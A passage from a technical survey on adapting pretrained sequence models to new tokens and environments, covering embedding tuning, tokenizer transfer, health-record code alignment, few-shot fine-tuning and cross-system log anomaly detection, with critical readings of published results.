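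If two known tokens behave identically, γ is zero and the theorem gives no bound. Near-duplicate medical codes, such as the five for aspirin, are close to this case. The missing bound does little harm in practice, because confusing two identical rows leaves the predictions unchanged.

### Combining several known tokens

Few new tokens behave exactly like an old one. In the more general result, the new input embedding is a weighted sum of old ones:

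e(u) = Σ α_v e(v), with at most s of the weights α_v different from zero.

The rest of the network, f, turns this vector into the new row, q_u = f(e(u)). Suppose the file model's scores are a linear function of the input embedding, so that adding embeddings adds their scores. With s = 2, the weighted sum 1.5 × open − 0.5 × read gives read a probability of 0.77 and write 0.18, and lowers the loss on the ten fetches from 0.607 to 0.546. The lowest loss any row could reach on those events is 0.500. The negative weight is useful because a plain average of existing rows could never give read more than 0.70.

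The second theorem bounds R, the largest KL divergence between any new token's true row and its estimated one. With probability at least 1 − δ, and once N is at least of the order of m ln(m/δ),

R ≤ ε + O(√((m ln² c / N) × (ln(m/δ) + s ln(T / (c s ε))))), for the best choice of ε > 0.

The O notation omits constants that depend on the embeddings and on how smoothly f responds to them. For a fixed error, the number of examples per new token grows roughly in proportion to s, the number of known tokens in the combination. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples. Pethkar and colleagues call the requirement independent of the vocabulary size. This ignores the ln T term, but that term is small, and increasing the vocabulary from 30,000 to 120,000 tokens adds only 1.4 to the logarithm.

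The theorem assumes a search over combinations of at most s tokens. Embedding tuning instead adjusts the new token's vector directly, without limiting how many known tokens are needed to express it. If a model's embeddings have 3,072 dimensions and its vocabulary spans them all, any vector is a combination of at most 3,072 known token embeddings. Embedding tuning can therefore succeed even if the new token is not a mixture of just a few old ones.

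### When the old predictions stay the same

Real models use much more than the last token, so Pethkar and colleagues extend their results by treating each sequence of K tokens as a single state. They estimate that if about b tokens can plausibly follow any given token, m new tokens create about m × b^(K−1) new contexts. With b = 10 and K = 5, one new token creates about 10,000 new contexts, and the theorem would require examples of all of them. Networks need far fewer examples in practice because they use the same learned vector for a token in every context. The theorems don't use this fact, so they don't really explain why embedding tuning works with so little data.

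They also assume that all new tokens are equally common. In a log, some new templates may appear thousands of times and others only once, and the rare ones may be the ones that indicate faults.

For forgetting, the crucial assumption is that old tokens never lead to new ones. The file example breaks it at once, since every fetch follows an open. A model that never predicts fetch would raise an alarm at each one, however well it reads them. The engineers therefore have to train the output embedding too, and fetch then takes probability from the old tokens. If fetch receives probability r in some context, every old token v there ends up with

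p_new(v) = p_old(v) × (1 − r)

and the loss on that token rises by −ln(1 − r). With r = 0.50 after an open, the loss on a read rises by 0.693 nats, exactly as it did when the engineers trained the whole table. With r = 0.001, the rise is only 0.001.

Embedding tuning causes no forgetting if three conditions hold. All the old weights must stay fixed, including the output embeddings, where Han and colleagues found much of the damage from ordinary training. The source data must still split into the same tokens. And the new tokens must get no probability in source contexts, which engineers can ensure by blocking them whenever the model runs on the source environment. Embedding tuning is also easy to undo, since deleting the new rows restores the original model exactly.

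### Tests on operators, words and languages

Pethkar and colleagues first taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, to treat an unused special token as a multiplication sign. The training examples were products of whole numbers up to 100. Embedding tuning changed only the token's 3,072 numbers, while full fine-tuning changed every weight. After 1,000 examples, the accuracies were:

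| | New symbol as multiplication | a * b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 63.5% | 100.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Embedding tuning | 81.4% | 63.7% | 100.0% |

The fully fine-tuned model answered 76.2% of the addition problems with the correct product, so it had not lost its general ability to do arithmetic. Embedding tuning left addition intact and was already accurate after about 500 examples.

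The new symbol, which scored 81.4%, also worked better than the four existing symbols and words tested for multiplication. The original model scored between 58.4% and 65.2% with "*", "×", "times" and "multiplies", and 73.2% when Pethkar and colleagues combined its answers to all four. They take this as support for the idea that the new vector is a sparse combination of multiplication words. But the new symbol outscored the combined answers too, so its vector may also encode something that none of those words do, such as a cue to answer with a bare number.

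Two more tests compared embedding tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and with prompt tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the input. One used 1,000 sentences in which 100 nonsense words replaced real ones, such as "The fiber in glor helps regulate blood zorp levels". The other used 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Spanish, German or Arabic. Each cell gives the loss on the new material, followed by the change in loss on ordinary English text.

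| Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | Embedding tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words, Llama-3.2-1B | 4.57, +0.70 | 3.55, +2.34 | 6.37, +1.56 | 3.50, 0.00 |
| Nonsense words, Phi-3.5 Mini | 3.28, +9.10 | 6.01, +8.80 | 1.87, +0.39 | 2.75, 0.00 |
| Nonsense words, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.22, +7.37 | 3.86, +8.60 | 4.62, +0.01 | 3.37, 0.00 |
| Spanish, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.56, +9.83 | 3.17, +0.66 | 3.45, −0.03 | 2.30, −0.04 |
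| German, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.80, +9.81 | 3.29, +0.49 | 3.63, −0.03 | 3.27, −0.08 |
| Arabic, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.95, +11.95 | 3.95, +0.46 | 4.34, +0.06 | 2.82, 0.00 |

Embedding tuning has the lowest loss on the new material in every row except Phi-3.5 Mini's. That model generated the sentences, which Pethkar and colleagues suspect favoured prompt tuning. They also trained the output embeddings of the nonsense words, so the theorem does not guarantee the measured zeros in the last column. By the formula above, a rise that rounds to 0.00 means that the nonsense words received less than about 0.5% of the probability on ordinary text.

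The rival methods probably look worse here than they should. Full fine-tuning on Spanish raised Qwen2.5-3B's English loss from 2.01 to 11.84. A model that gave each of Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens the same probability would score 11.93. Han and colleagues measured a rise of only 0.657 nats for Korean after training on 40 million tokens, whereas the 1,000 passages used here, at no more than 256 tokens each, total at most 256,000. Such a large increase suggests that the learning rate was too high or that training made too many passes over the data. LoRA and prompt tuning were at a different disadvantage because they couldn't adjust the embeddings of the new words, and learning new words was the main difficulty of the test.

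The small improvements in English are also odd. If the old weights are fixed and English text splits into the same tokens, new tokens can only take probability away from the old ones, so the English loss cannot fall. Pethkar and colleagues suggest that learning Spanish or German may help with English because the languages are related. A more likely explanation is that some of the English test text contained the new tokens (in foreign names, for example), which would break the second condition for zero forgetting.

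### Choosing the starting vector

A good starting vector for a new embedding can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. This matters most in tokenizer transfer, where engineers replace the program that splits text into tokens and may need tens of thousands of new embeddings at once.

The simplest rule is Fast Vocabulary Transfer. It copies the embeddings of tokens that both vocabularies share and gives each new token the average of its old pieces:

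e(u) = (e(w_1) + … + e(w_n)) / n, where w_1 to w_n are the tokens into which the old tokenizer splits u.

If "prefetch" becomes a single token, its vector starts as the average of the vectors for "pre" and "fetch". Averaging needs only the old model, and *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier comparisons in which it was competitive with other methods. Like subword splitting, averaging rarely helps with log templates or medical codes.

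The other rules use a second set of embeddings that already includes the new token. In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) had a sentence encoder with a 20,000-word vocabulary. They took pretrained word vectors v that covered many more words, and used the words common to both sets to fit a matrix W by least squares, so that e(t) ≈ W v(t). Multiplying any other word's vector by W gave that word an input embedding. This expanded the vocabulary to 930,911 words without changing the encoder, but opposites still ended up close together. For example, the nearest neighbours of "vindicate" included both "exonerate" and "undermine".

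Orthogonal matching pursuit, which Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025) apply to language models in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, needs a donor model that knows the new token and shares part of its vocabulary with the base model. It approximates the new token's donor embedding d(u) as a combination of at most k shared tokens, then applies the same weights to the base model's embeddings:

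d(u) ≈ Σ α_j d(j), then e(u) = Σ α_j e(j), with both sums over the k chosen tokens.

The algorithm builds the combination one token at a time. It picks the shared token whose vector has the largest dot product (ignoring sign) with the target, subtracts the best multiple of that vector, and repeats the search on the remainder, refitting all the weights at each step. The text vectors from the previous section can stand in for a donor. The target is v(fetch) = (3, 0, 1), and the vector for read, (4, 1, 0), has the largest dot product with it, 12. Subtracting 0.71 × read leaves (0.18, −0.71, 1.00), which open matches best. The refitted combination is 0.62 × read + 0.35 × open, found without any training on the new log. If the file model's scores are again linear in the embedding, read now has a probability of 0.53 after a fetch, up from 0.40 when the engineers replaced fetch with read.

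Goddard and Fernandes Neto replaced the tokenizer of Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, with Llama 3's. The two vocabularies share about 54% of their tokens. With the researchers' method of computing embeddings for the new tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64.5% to 62.2%. It fell to 59.4% when every new token got the same average vector, and to 58.5% when they all got zeros. For a different pair of models, the method computed about 41,000 embeddings in 38 seconds on one processor with k = 8.

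Arithmetic accuracy fell much more, from 55.9% to 14.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits in threes, while Mistral NeMo's splits them into single digits, so most number tokens had no counterpart. When Goddard and Fernandes Neto moved NeMo's tokenizer into a Qwen model that also used single-digit tokens, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 78.0%. The plain average vector did slightly better there, at 79.0%, so the way the tokenizers split numbers mattered far more than the choice of starting vectors.

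Interpolation between anchor tokens uses the same kind of donor. Geng and Yang (2026), in *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?*, compute the cosine similarity between the new token and every shared token, or anchor, in the donor's embeddings. A function called sparsemax turns the similarities into weights that are never negative, add up to 1 and are mostly zero:

a = sparsemax(cos(d(u), d(j)) for every anchor j), then e(u) = Σ a_j e(j).

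The result always lies among the anchors, whereas matching pursuit can also use negative weights, like the −0.5 × read in the earlier example.

Geng and Yang used this rule to give ModernBERT, a text encoder, the vocabulary of an older model. Of the tokens in that vocabulary, 43.6% were new to ModernBERT. They then trained each version for a search task. The table gives the average search quality on 13 test sets (nDCG@10, on a scale of 0 to 100), with and without 20,000 steps of embedding-only training before the search training.

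| Starting vectors of new tokens | Without embedding training | With embedding training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| One average vector for all | 49.7 | 51.8 |
| Average of old pieces | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Interpolation between anchors | 51.1 | 52.4 |

The starting vectors mattered mainly when there was no embedding training. Without it, averaging the vectors of the old tokenizer's pieces did worst, perhaps because many splits are meaningless. For example, "centimetres" was split into "cent", "imet" and "res", while interpolation placed it near "centimeters" and "cm". With anchors, 500 steps of embedding training were enough to reach 52.2.

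Goddard and Fernandes Neto also saw the gap between two initialisation methods, matching pursuit and FOCUS, narrow after further training on 2 billion tokens. On ordinary text, matching pursuit started at 0.716 bits per byte and FOCUS at 0.887 (lower is better), and both finished at 0.673. Matching pursuit still scored higher on MMLU, 37.3% to 34.4%.

A new token's embedding is useless if the tokenizer never produces that token. Many tokenizers build tokens by merging smaller pieces in a fixed order. If the original tokenizer already forms "information" from "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" has no effect. Purason and colleagues added 32,000 tokens to Llama 3's tokenizer in the usual way, by training a separate tokenizer and copying over its new tokens. Averaged over 70 languages, 11.8% of the added tokens never appeared in 10,000 documents. Continuing the original tokenizer's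 merging process on the new text instead reduced this to 7.1%.

The main obstacle for logs is the small number of shared tokens. Language models share tens of thousands, but an HDFS detector has only 29 templates in total. That is too few to fit a matrix between spaces with hundreds of dimensions, and it leaves few anchors to choose from. Learning directly from examples of the new template is therefore probably better.

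### Aligning codes between health systems

Health systems, by contrast, have so many unfamiliar codes that learning a vector for each would take an enormous amount of data. By the theorems above, the required number of examples grows at least in proportion to m, the number of new tokens, so merging codes that mean the same thing reduces the amount of data needed. Merging them also lets the model learn about a treatment from both countries' patients.

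*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* does this for EHR-FM, a model trained on the records of over 5 million patients in Taiwan and the United States. Before training, the researchers converted the local codes into shared international systems:

| Type of code | Local codes | Shared codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 85,245 | 3,566 | 23.9 to 1 |
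| Procedures | 8,117 | 3,262 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Laboratory tests | 2,628 | 1,527 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Diagnoses | 18,662 | 16,418 | 1.1 to 1 |
| All | 114,652 | 24,773 | 4.6 to 1 |

The study used official conversion tables where these existed. In its current version, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed matches for the roughly 4,700 remaining codes, at a cost of about $11. Discarding its low-confidence answers left 3,475 mappings to procedure codes. Codes with no match kept their own tokens.

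This mapping happens before training, unlike remapping at the moment of use, so the model learns what each shared code means in both countries. But on average, 24 Taiwanese drug codes share one international code, so any differences in brand or dose among them are lost.

The researchers also tested EHR-FM on EHRSHOT, the Stanford records, where more than 20% of the codes did not match before alignment. When predicting new diagnoses from a few local examples, the 160-million-parameter version beat a similar-sized model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients in nearly every comparison. They also trained a model only on Taiwanese records, then fine-tuned it to predict disease in American patients. Its average precision over 11 diseases was 0.316, compared with 0.290 for a model without that earlier training. Both experiments show that knowledge transfers between aligned systems, but neither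 tested unaligned codes, so they don't show how much of the transfer depends on the alignment. Shared codebooks, which describe events from different sources with a common set of learned codes, are another way to avoid separate vocabularies.

### Symbols whose names carry no meaning

Some tokens have no meaning of their own. In the log "open A, open B, close A", the names only distinguish two files, and swapping A and B throughout would not change the log's meaning. Learning a separate vector for each name wastes data, and a name that appears for the first time has no vector.

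Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, designed a transformer that treats such symbols alike. It makes one copy of the sequence, called a stream, for each symbol. In A's stream, every A becomes "this one" and every B becomes "another one", and in B's stream the roles are reversed. The same weights process all the streams, and the network averages them to share information. The score for predicting A comes from A's stream, while the scores for ordinary tokens are averages over all streams. Renaming the symbols only reorders the streams, and an average does not depend on order. Işık and Li therefore prove that, for any renaming g of these symbols, the model M satisfies

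M(g(x)) = g(M(x))

In other words, renaming the input renames the output in the same way and has no other effect.

They tested this on logic problems in which the model must find values that make a formula true. In one training set, the symbols always first appeared in the same order. An ordinary transformer trained on this set solved only 41.6% of normal test problems, compared with 95.6% after training on varied data. The symbol-invariant model solved 98.0% despite the restricted training. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since superseded, solved 99.7% of these problems but often gave a different answer when the symbols were renamed. A formula can have many correct solutions, so a different answer isn't necessarily wrong.

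Engineers can convert an existing model by reusing one symbol's embedding to mean "this one" and another symbol's to mean "another one", then fine-tuning the model. On problems in temporal logic, which describes how conditions change over time, a converted model solved 94.8% after one pass through the training data, compared with 98.0% for the original. But it could handle ten symbols instead of five, and it solved 92.4% of the problems with ten.

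The method suits file names, session numbers and other identifiers, which log templates normally discard. It would not help with fetch, because fetch and read are different operations that a model should not treat as interchangeable. The computation needed for attention also grows in proportion to the number of streams. Işık and Li tested up to ten symbols, while a busy server may have thousands of files open. Their model also cannot output a symbol that is missing from its input, so it could never predict the name of a file that has not yet appeared in the log.

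## Few-shot fine-tuning on the new environment

Embedding tuning can teach the file model about fetch but not about the missing close, because the probability of an open directly after a read cannot rise above 0.02 while the old weights stay fixed. The engineers have to change some of those weights, and they may have only a few dozen examples from the new computer. Few-shot fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on this little data. The main decision is how much of the network to train.

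### From one new layer to the whole network

The smallest option is a new output layer on a frozen model. The model turns each history into its context vector h, as before. The engineers train only a weight vector a and a constant c, which turn h into the probability of some outcome, such as "this stretch of log contains a fault":

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · h + c)))

This is logistic regression with h as its input. If h has 768 dimensions, a common size, there are 769 numbers to train.

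Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the matrices inside the network. For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α / r) B A

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, such as 4, and the constant α scales the change. Training updates A and B but leaves W fixed. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. At r = 4, its A and B have 6,144 entries in total, about 1% as many.

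A rank-1 update is enough to teach the file model about the missing close. Let W hold the output embeddings, one row per token, and set r = α = 1, so that A h is a single number. Suppose training makes A h equal to 3.04 when the last event was a read and 0 otherwise, and makes B equal to 1 in the row for open and 0 elsewhere. After a read, the score for open then rises by 3.04, which raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.30. The probabilities of read and close each drop from 0.40 to 0.29, and the predictions after any other event stay the same.

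Log detectors already use methods of this kind. *Parameter efficient log anomaly detection based on pre training* (2023) describes a detector that applies LoRA to BERT, a text encoder, and trains 0.06% as many parameters as BERT has. With few labels, its F1 score was about 10 to 99% higher than those of four other detectors. The detectors differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training fewer weights. *LogFormer* adds adapters, which are small trainable modules, to a network already trained on another system's logs.

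The engineers could also train the top few layers, or every layer. The table compares the options for a typical 12-layer transformer with 768-dimensional vectors.

| What the engineers train | Numbers to train | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no output layer | 769 | How the model uses h |
| LoRA with r = 4 on two matrices per layer | 147,456 | How the model computes h, in a few directions per matrix |
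| The top two layers | About 14 million | The last steps in computing h |
| All 12 layers | About 85 million | Every step in computing h |

### Why small samples favour small changes

With 64 labelled stretches of log, even the 769-number output layer can fit its training data perfectly, whatever the labels are. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 64 points into any two groups, barring special arrangements such as two identical points. The engineers could assign the labels by tossing a coin and still reach 100% accuracy on the training set. So a small parameter count doesn't prevent overfitting by itself. The engineers also need to limit how far the parameters move, usually by adding a penalty to the loss:

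total loss = Σ −ln p(correct label) + λ |a|², with the sum running over the examples.

Fitting a pattern shared by many examples reduces the first term a lot and increases the second only a little. Fitting a quirk of one example increases the second term about as much but reduces the first far less. Training more layers gives the network more ways to fit such quirks, and stopping early or taking smaller steps limits this overfitting.

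Training only the output layer fails when h lacks information that the new environment requires. If two histories produce the same h, any output layer makes the same prediction for both. The file model uses only the last event, so "open, fetch, read" and "open, read" produce the same h. No output layer can learn that the second history is a fault on the new computer, however many examples the engineers collect. They would need a network that can remember more than one event, and they would have to train the layers that compute h.

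### A Stanford model at two other hospitals

Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, tested the smallest option on hospital records. They started with CLMBR-T-base, a 141-million-parameter transformer trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next code in a patient's history. They applied it to 37,960 inpatients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids; median age 7) and 44,055 adult inpatients in MIMIC-IV (median age 56).

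The researchers used eight yes/no prediction tasks. Three concerned death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other five concerned abnormal laboratory results: low blood sugar, low sodium, high potassium, low platelets and anaemia. For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the frozen model's vectors, using between 2 and 1,024 labelled patients, so few-shot training changed none of the model's 141 million weights.

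In a second version, they continued pretraining on unlabelled local records with the original next-code objective, then froze the model and trained the same linear layer. The baseline was gradient-boosted decision trees trained on counts of each patient's codes. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight tasks. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

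| Labelled patients | SickKids: Stanford model | SickKids: with continued pretraining | SickKids: boosted trees | MIMIC-IV: Stanford model | MIMIC-IV: with continued pretraining | MIMIC-IV: boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.621 | 0.530 | 0.593 | 0.612 | 0.543 |
| 8 | 0.691 | 0.719 | 0.573 | 0.651 | 0.704 | 0.561 |
| 32 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.586 | 0.725 | 0.765 | 0.567 |
| 128 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.752 | 0.758 | 0.798 | 0.710 |
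| 1,024 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.809 | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.775 |
| All | 0.880 | 0.901 | 0.855 | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.807 |

The pretrained model far outperformed boosted trees when labels were few, and continued pretraining helped at every sample size. Guo and colleagues conclude that 128 labels, less than 1% of the total, were enough to match boosted trees trained on all the data. However, the model's averages with 128 labels were slightly lower, at 0.850 against 0.855 at SickKids and 0.798 against 0.807 in MIMIC-IV. In MIMIC-IV, the model needed 1,024 labels to match the boosted trees.

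Some of the early lead may reflect a weak baseline. The researchers allowed 100 or 300 leaves per tree, which makes little sense for 32 patients, and the trees' score at SickKids rose from 0.586 to 0.704 between 32 and 64 labels. A logistic regression on the same counts would have been a fairer comparison.

With all the labels, the Stanford model's lead over the trees was statistically significant only after continued pretraining. Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For low sodium at SickKids, which only 92 patients had, the model with continued pretraining scored 0.957 and the trees 0.783. For long stays, the most common outcome at both hospitals, the trees scored higher (0.866 to 0.839 at SickKids and 0.831 to 0.823 in MIMIC-IV). Transferred knowledge seems to matter most when the outcome is rare.

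The Stanford model did this while missing much of each record, because it dropped every code outside the 65,536 most frequent in its original training data. As a result, it processed 50.9% fewer events at SickKids and 30.9% fewer in MIMIC-IV than models pretrained from scratch on each hospital's own records. With all the labels, those local models scored 0.900 and 0.850, significantly better than the unmodified Stanford model. Continued pretraining closed the gap without adding the missing codes to the vocabulary.

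But continued pretraining is not a few-shot method. Matching a local model took about 10% of the SickKids pretraining data or 40% of the MIMIC-IV data, which is more than 100,000 patients in either case. The 128 labels were enough only when combined with many unlabelled local records. This is less of a problem for logs, since a busy server can produce millions of unlabelled lines in a day.

The study also doesn't show that freezing the model was the best choice. Guo and colleagues call it "a conservative approach" and did not compare it with LoRA or with training every layer.

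### Correcting for balanced samples

In most of the small training sets, half the patients had the outcome. This gave the model enough positive examples to learn from, but it also taught the model that the outcome is common. If only 2% of patients really have it, the predicted risks will be much too high. Guo and colleagues corrected each predicted risk p using the true rate b:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − b) / b)

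For b = 0.02, (1 − b) / b is 49, so a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 49) = 0.02. This equals the average risk because, in a balanced sample, a score of 0.5 means that the record gives no evidence either way. A raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.16, and even 0.99 becomes only 0.67.

The correction never changes how patients rank by predicted risk, so it doesn't affect AUROC. It matters when someone acts on the predicted risk itself, for example by calling a doctor whenever it exceeds 10%.

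The formula assumes that half the training sample was positive. SickKids had too few positive patients for this in the largest samples of some tasks. A balanced set of 1,024 needs 512 positive patients, but the hospital had only 216 deaths and 92 cases of low sodium. The researchers used all the positive patients they had, but these made up less than half the sample, so the raw scores were already lower and the formula reduced them too far. This may be why the average gap between predicted and actual risk at SickKids grew from 0.008 with 128 labels to 0.014 with 1,024.

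### New words from one to five examples

Arthaud, Bawden and Birch (2021) ran an early test of training the network itself on very few examples, reported in *Few-shot learning through contextual data augmentation*. They wanted a machine translation system to learn new words from a journalist's corrections. They removed every sentence containing any of 96 English words from the training data of a Gujarati-to-English system, then gave the trained system 1 to 20 example sentences for each word.

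Plain fine-tuning on these sentences taught the system the new words but made its other translations worse, so the researchers also created artificial examples. They used BERT to find words in old sentences that appeared in contexts similar to the new word's, and replaced them with the new word. For instance, given a sentence about a nuclear power plant, the method could change "coal" to "nuclear" in a sentence about a coal plant. Some replacements produced nonsense, such as "He's drinking nuclear juice".

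At the faster of two training speeds, all but one of the methods needed only one example per word to translate the new words more accurately than a reference system that had seen each word 313 times on average, but overall translation quality fell. At the slower speed, only a mixture of artificial examples and random old sentences improved overall quality. With three examples per word, this mixture nearly matched the reference system on both new-word accuracy and overall quality. Even with the best mixture at the faster speed, accuracy varied widely between words. It was 1.00 for "Sulawesi", 0.37 for "moustache" and 0.00 for "niece".

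Arthaud and colleagues had no separate data for choosing the training settings, so they picked settings that gave the methods similar accuracy on the test words. A newsroom would therefore probably do somewhat worse on words it had not tested. The artificial examples would also be riskier in a log. A nonsensical sentence about juice does little harm, but swapping fetch into the wrong place could create a faulty sequence and teach the detector that it is normal.

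### Log detectors trained to adapt

Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that work well on the source data. Meta-learning looks for weights that work well after a little more training. Each practice task i has two small sets of examples. The algorithm takes one training step on the first set and measures the loss on the second:

θ_i = θ − δ ∇L_i(θ), using the first set

θ ← θ − η Σ ∇L_i(θ_i), using the second set, with the sum running over the tasks and the gradient taken with respect to θ

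θ stands for the starting weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and δ and η for step sizes. The second line adjusts the starting weights according to how well the model did after its practice step, so that a few examples from a new system should move it a long way in a useful direction.

*MetaLog* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applied this to logs and reports an F1 score above 80% using labels for 1% of the target system's anomalous sessions and 10% or 30% of its normal ones. That means about 14,800 normal and 363 anomalous sessions for Blue Gene/L, and about 55,800 normal and 168 anomalous sessions for HDFS. This is far more than a handful, although labelling normal sessions is easier than finding faults. An older detector, LogTransfer, instead trains on labelled logs from both systems and shares part of its network between them. It used 200 anomalous sessions from the target system,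 according to *Cross-System Software Log-based Anomaly Detection Using Meta-Learning* (Wang, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2024).

Two methods from 2025 use no target labels in training. One, *ZeroLog* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025), combines meta-learning with a second classifier that predicts which system a log came from. The main network learns to detect anomalies on the source system while making the two systems' logs indistinguishable to that classifier. This is intended to leave features that mean the same on both systems, such as the general shape of a timeout.

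Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *FusionLog*, add a step for logs that have no counterpart on the source system. They score each sequence by its least familiar event and send the unfamiliar sequences to a large language model, which labels them as normal or anomalous. The small detector then trains on the labels that it agrees with and is confident about. This repeats for five rounds with a gradually lower confidence threshold. Their comparison also includes the older detectors, with these F1 scores:

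| Detector | Target labels | HDFS to Blue Gene/L | Blue Gene/L to HDFS | OpenStack to HDFS | OpenStack to Blue Gene/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogTransfer | Normal, plus 1% of anomalies | 75.6 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| MetaLog | Normal, plus 1% of anomalies | 92.9 | 81.5 | 75.9 | 82.4 |
| MetaLog | Normal only | 6.9 | 43.9 | 32.1 | 3.3 |
| ZeroLog | None | 86.0 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| FusionLog | None | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 94.7 |

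(OpenStack is a system for running cloud servers. ZeroLog's scores come from its own tests.)

MetaLog depends almost entirely on its few labelled anomalies. Without the 363 from Blue Gene/L, its F1 fell from 92.9 to 6.9 because it caught fewer than 4% of the anomalies.

FusionLog's results show that a transferred detector fails when the patterns are new. On Blue Gene/L sequences that resembled something in HDFS, the small detector scored above 93. On the other sequences, it scored 54 and missed more than half of the anomalies. Training on the language model's labels raised that score to 89. So when the target system has faults that the source system lacks, the detector has to learn them from target data, wherever the labels come from.

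The "no labels" results are less impressive than they look, because about half of the unlabelled HDFS logs used in training were anomalous. Only 2.9% of sessions in the full HDFS log are anomalous, so drawing a balanced sample requires knowing which ones they are. Balancing also makes ZeroLog's task easier. If half of the source logs but only 3% of the target logs are anomalous, a network that makes the two sets look alike must make many healthy target logs look anomalous.

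FusionLog's HDFS test set may have been balanced too. In the same comparison, the language model alone had a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.5% on HDFS, which is almost exactly what flagging every session would give on a test set that was half anomalies. If FusionLog was tested on that mixture, its precision of 95.6% and recall of 90.7% imply that it flagged about 4% of healthy sessions. At the same rates, it would raise roughly 22,700 false alarms and 15,300 real ones over the full HDFS log, a precision of about 40%.

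Wang and colleagues tested another meta-learning detector, CroSysLog, which classifies individual log lines. They trained it on logs from Blue Gene/L and Liberty, then adapted it to Thunderbird and Spirit with a few labelled lines from each. F1 was 97.6% on Thunderbird and 99.2% on Spirit, while detectors without this preparation scored between 24.8% and 72.3% with the same labels. A high score is easier to get on Spirit because two thirds of its lines are anomalous, so flagging every line would give an F1 of 80%. All four machines are supercomputers, so the results don't show how well CroSysLog would adapt to other kinds of system. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier detector that used no labels from the target system. It transferred well between Liberty and Spirit but scored zero on the other pairs they describe.

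If people are going to label some target logs, it makes sense to choose them carefully. *LogAction* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) starts with a detector trained on another system and selects two kinds of sequence for people to label: those least like that system's logs and those hardest for the detector to classify. With 2% of the target logs labelled, the average F1 over six pairs of systems was 93.0%. People therefore label the kinds of sequence on which FusionLog's small detector was weakest, but they would still have to label 1,700 sequences in a log of 85,000.

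### Memorised examples

A network can fit a few examples by memorising them instead of learning the pattern behind them. For language models this is also a privacy risk, because a model fine-tuned on raw logs might later reproduce a user name or an internal address.

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, found that engineers can largely predict which sequences a model will memorise. They fine-tuned models on a million sequences at a time and counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They left out any sequence the model could complete before fine-tuning. For Pythia-1.4B, the share of sequences memorised ranged from 0.015% for ordinary web text to 4.6% for company emails.

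They then trained a classifier to predict memorisation from measurements on the original model, including how surprising the sequence was, how well it compressed, and how much its loss fell after a single training step. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.999 on six kinds of text. Training it requires the results of one fine-tuning run, but a classifier trained on one kind of text or one model family usually worked on others.

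Removing the riskiest 10% of sequences before training reduced memorisation of computer code from 3.72% to 1.87%, and of mathematical web pages from 0.86% to 0.01%. Removing a random 10% barely changed either figure. Quality fell only slightly, with perplexity on new text of the same kind rising by at most 1.6%.

Borkar and colleagues trained for one pass over a million sequences, whereas few-shot fine-tuning might make 20 passes over 50 examples. They found that text repeated within the training data was more likely to be memorised. Multiple passes also repeat the text, so few-shot training probably carries a higher risk of memorisation. Their remedy would need to be changed for a model that predicts log templates, because much of what repeats in a log is routine operation, and a detector that never trained on it would raise false alarms.

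### Unstable results and oversized validation sets

With few examples, the result depends heavily on which ones the engineers have. Suppose one type of fault accounts for 10% of a system's anomalies. A random sample of eight anomalies will contain none of that type with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so two teams could easily train on different faults and report very different scores. With 64 anomalies, the probability falls to about 0.001.

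The first anomalies collected from a new system are less varied than a random sample because faults come in bursts. Blue Gene/L's anomalies have 41 labels, but a single incident can fill many log lines, so the first 64 anomalies after a move might all describe one broken part. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling their test data at random from the whole period of each log, which a team with a new system cannot do.

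Guo and colleagues handled the variation by drawing 20 different training sets at each size and averaging the results. The average is a fair estimate of typical performance, but a hospital that labels 32 patients has only one training set, and its model may perform much better or worse than the average.

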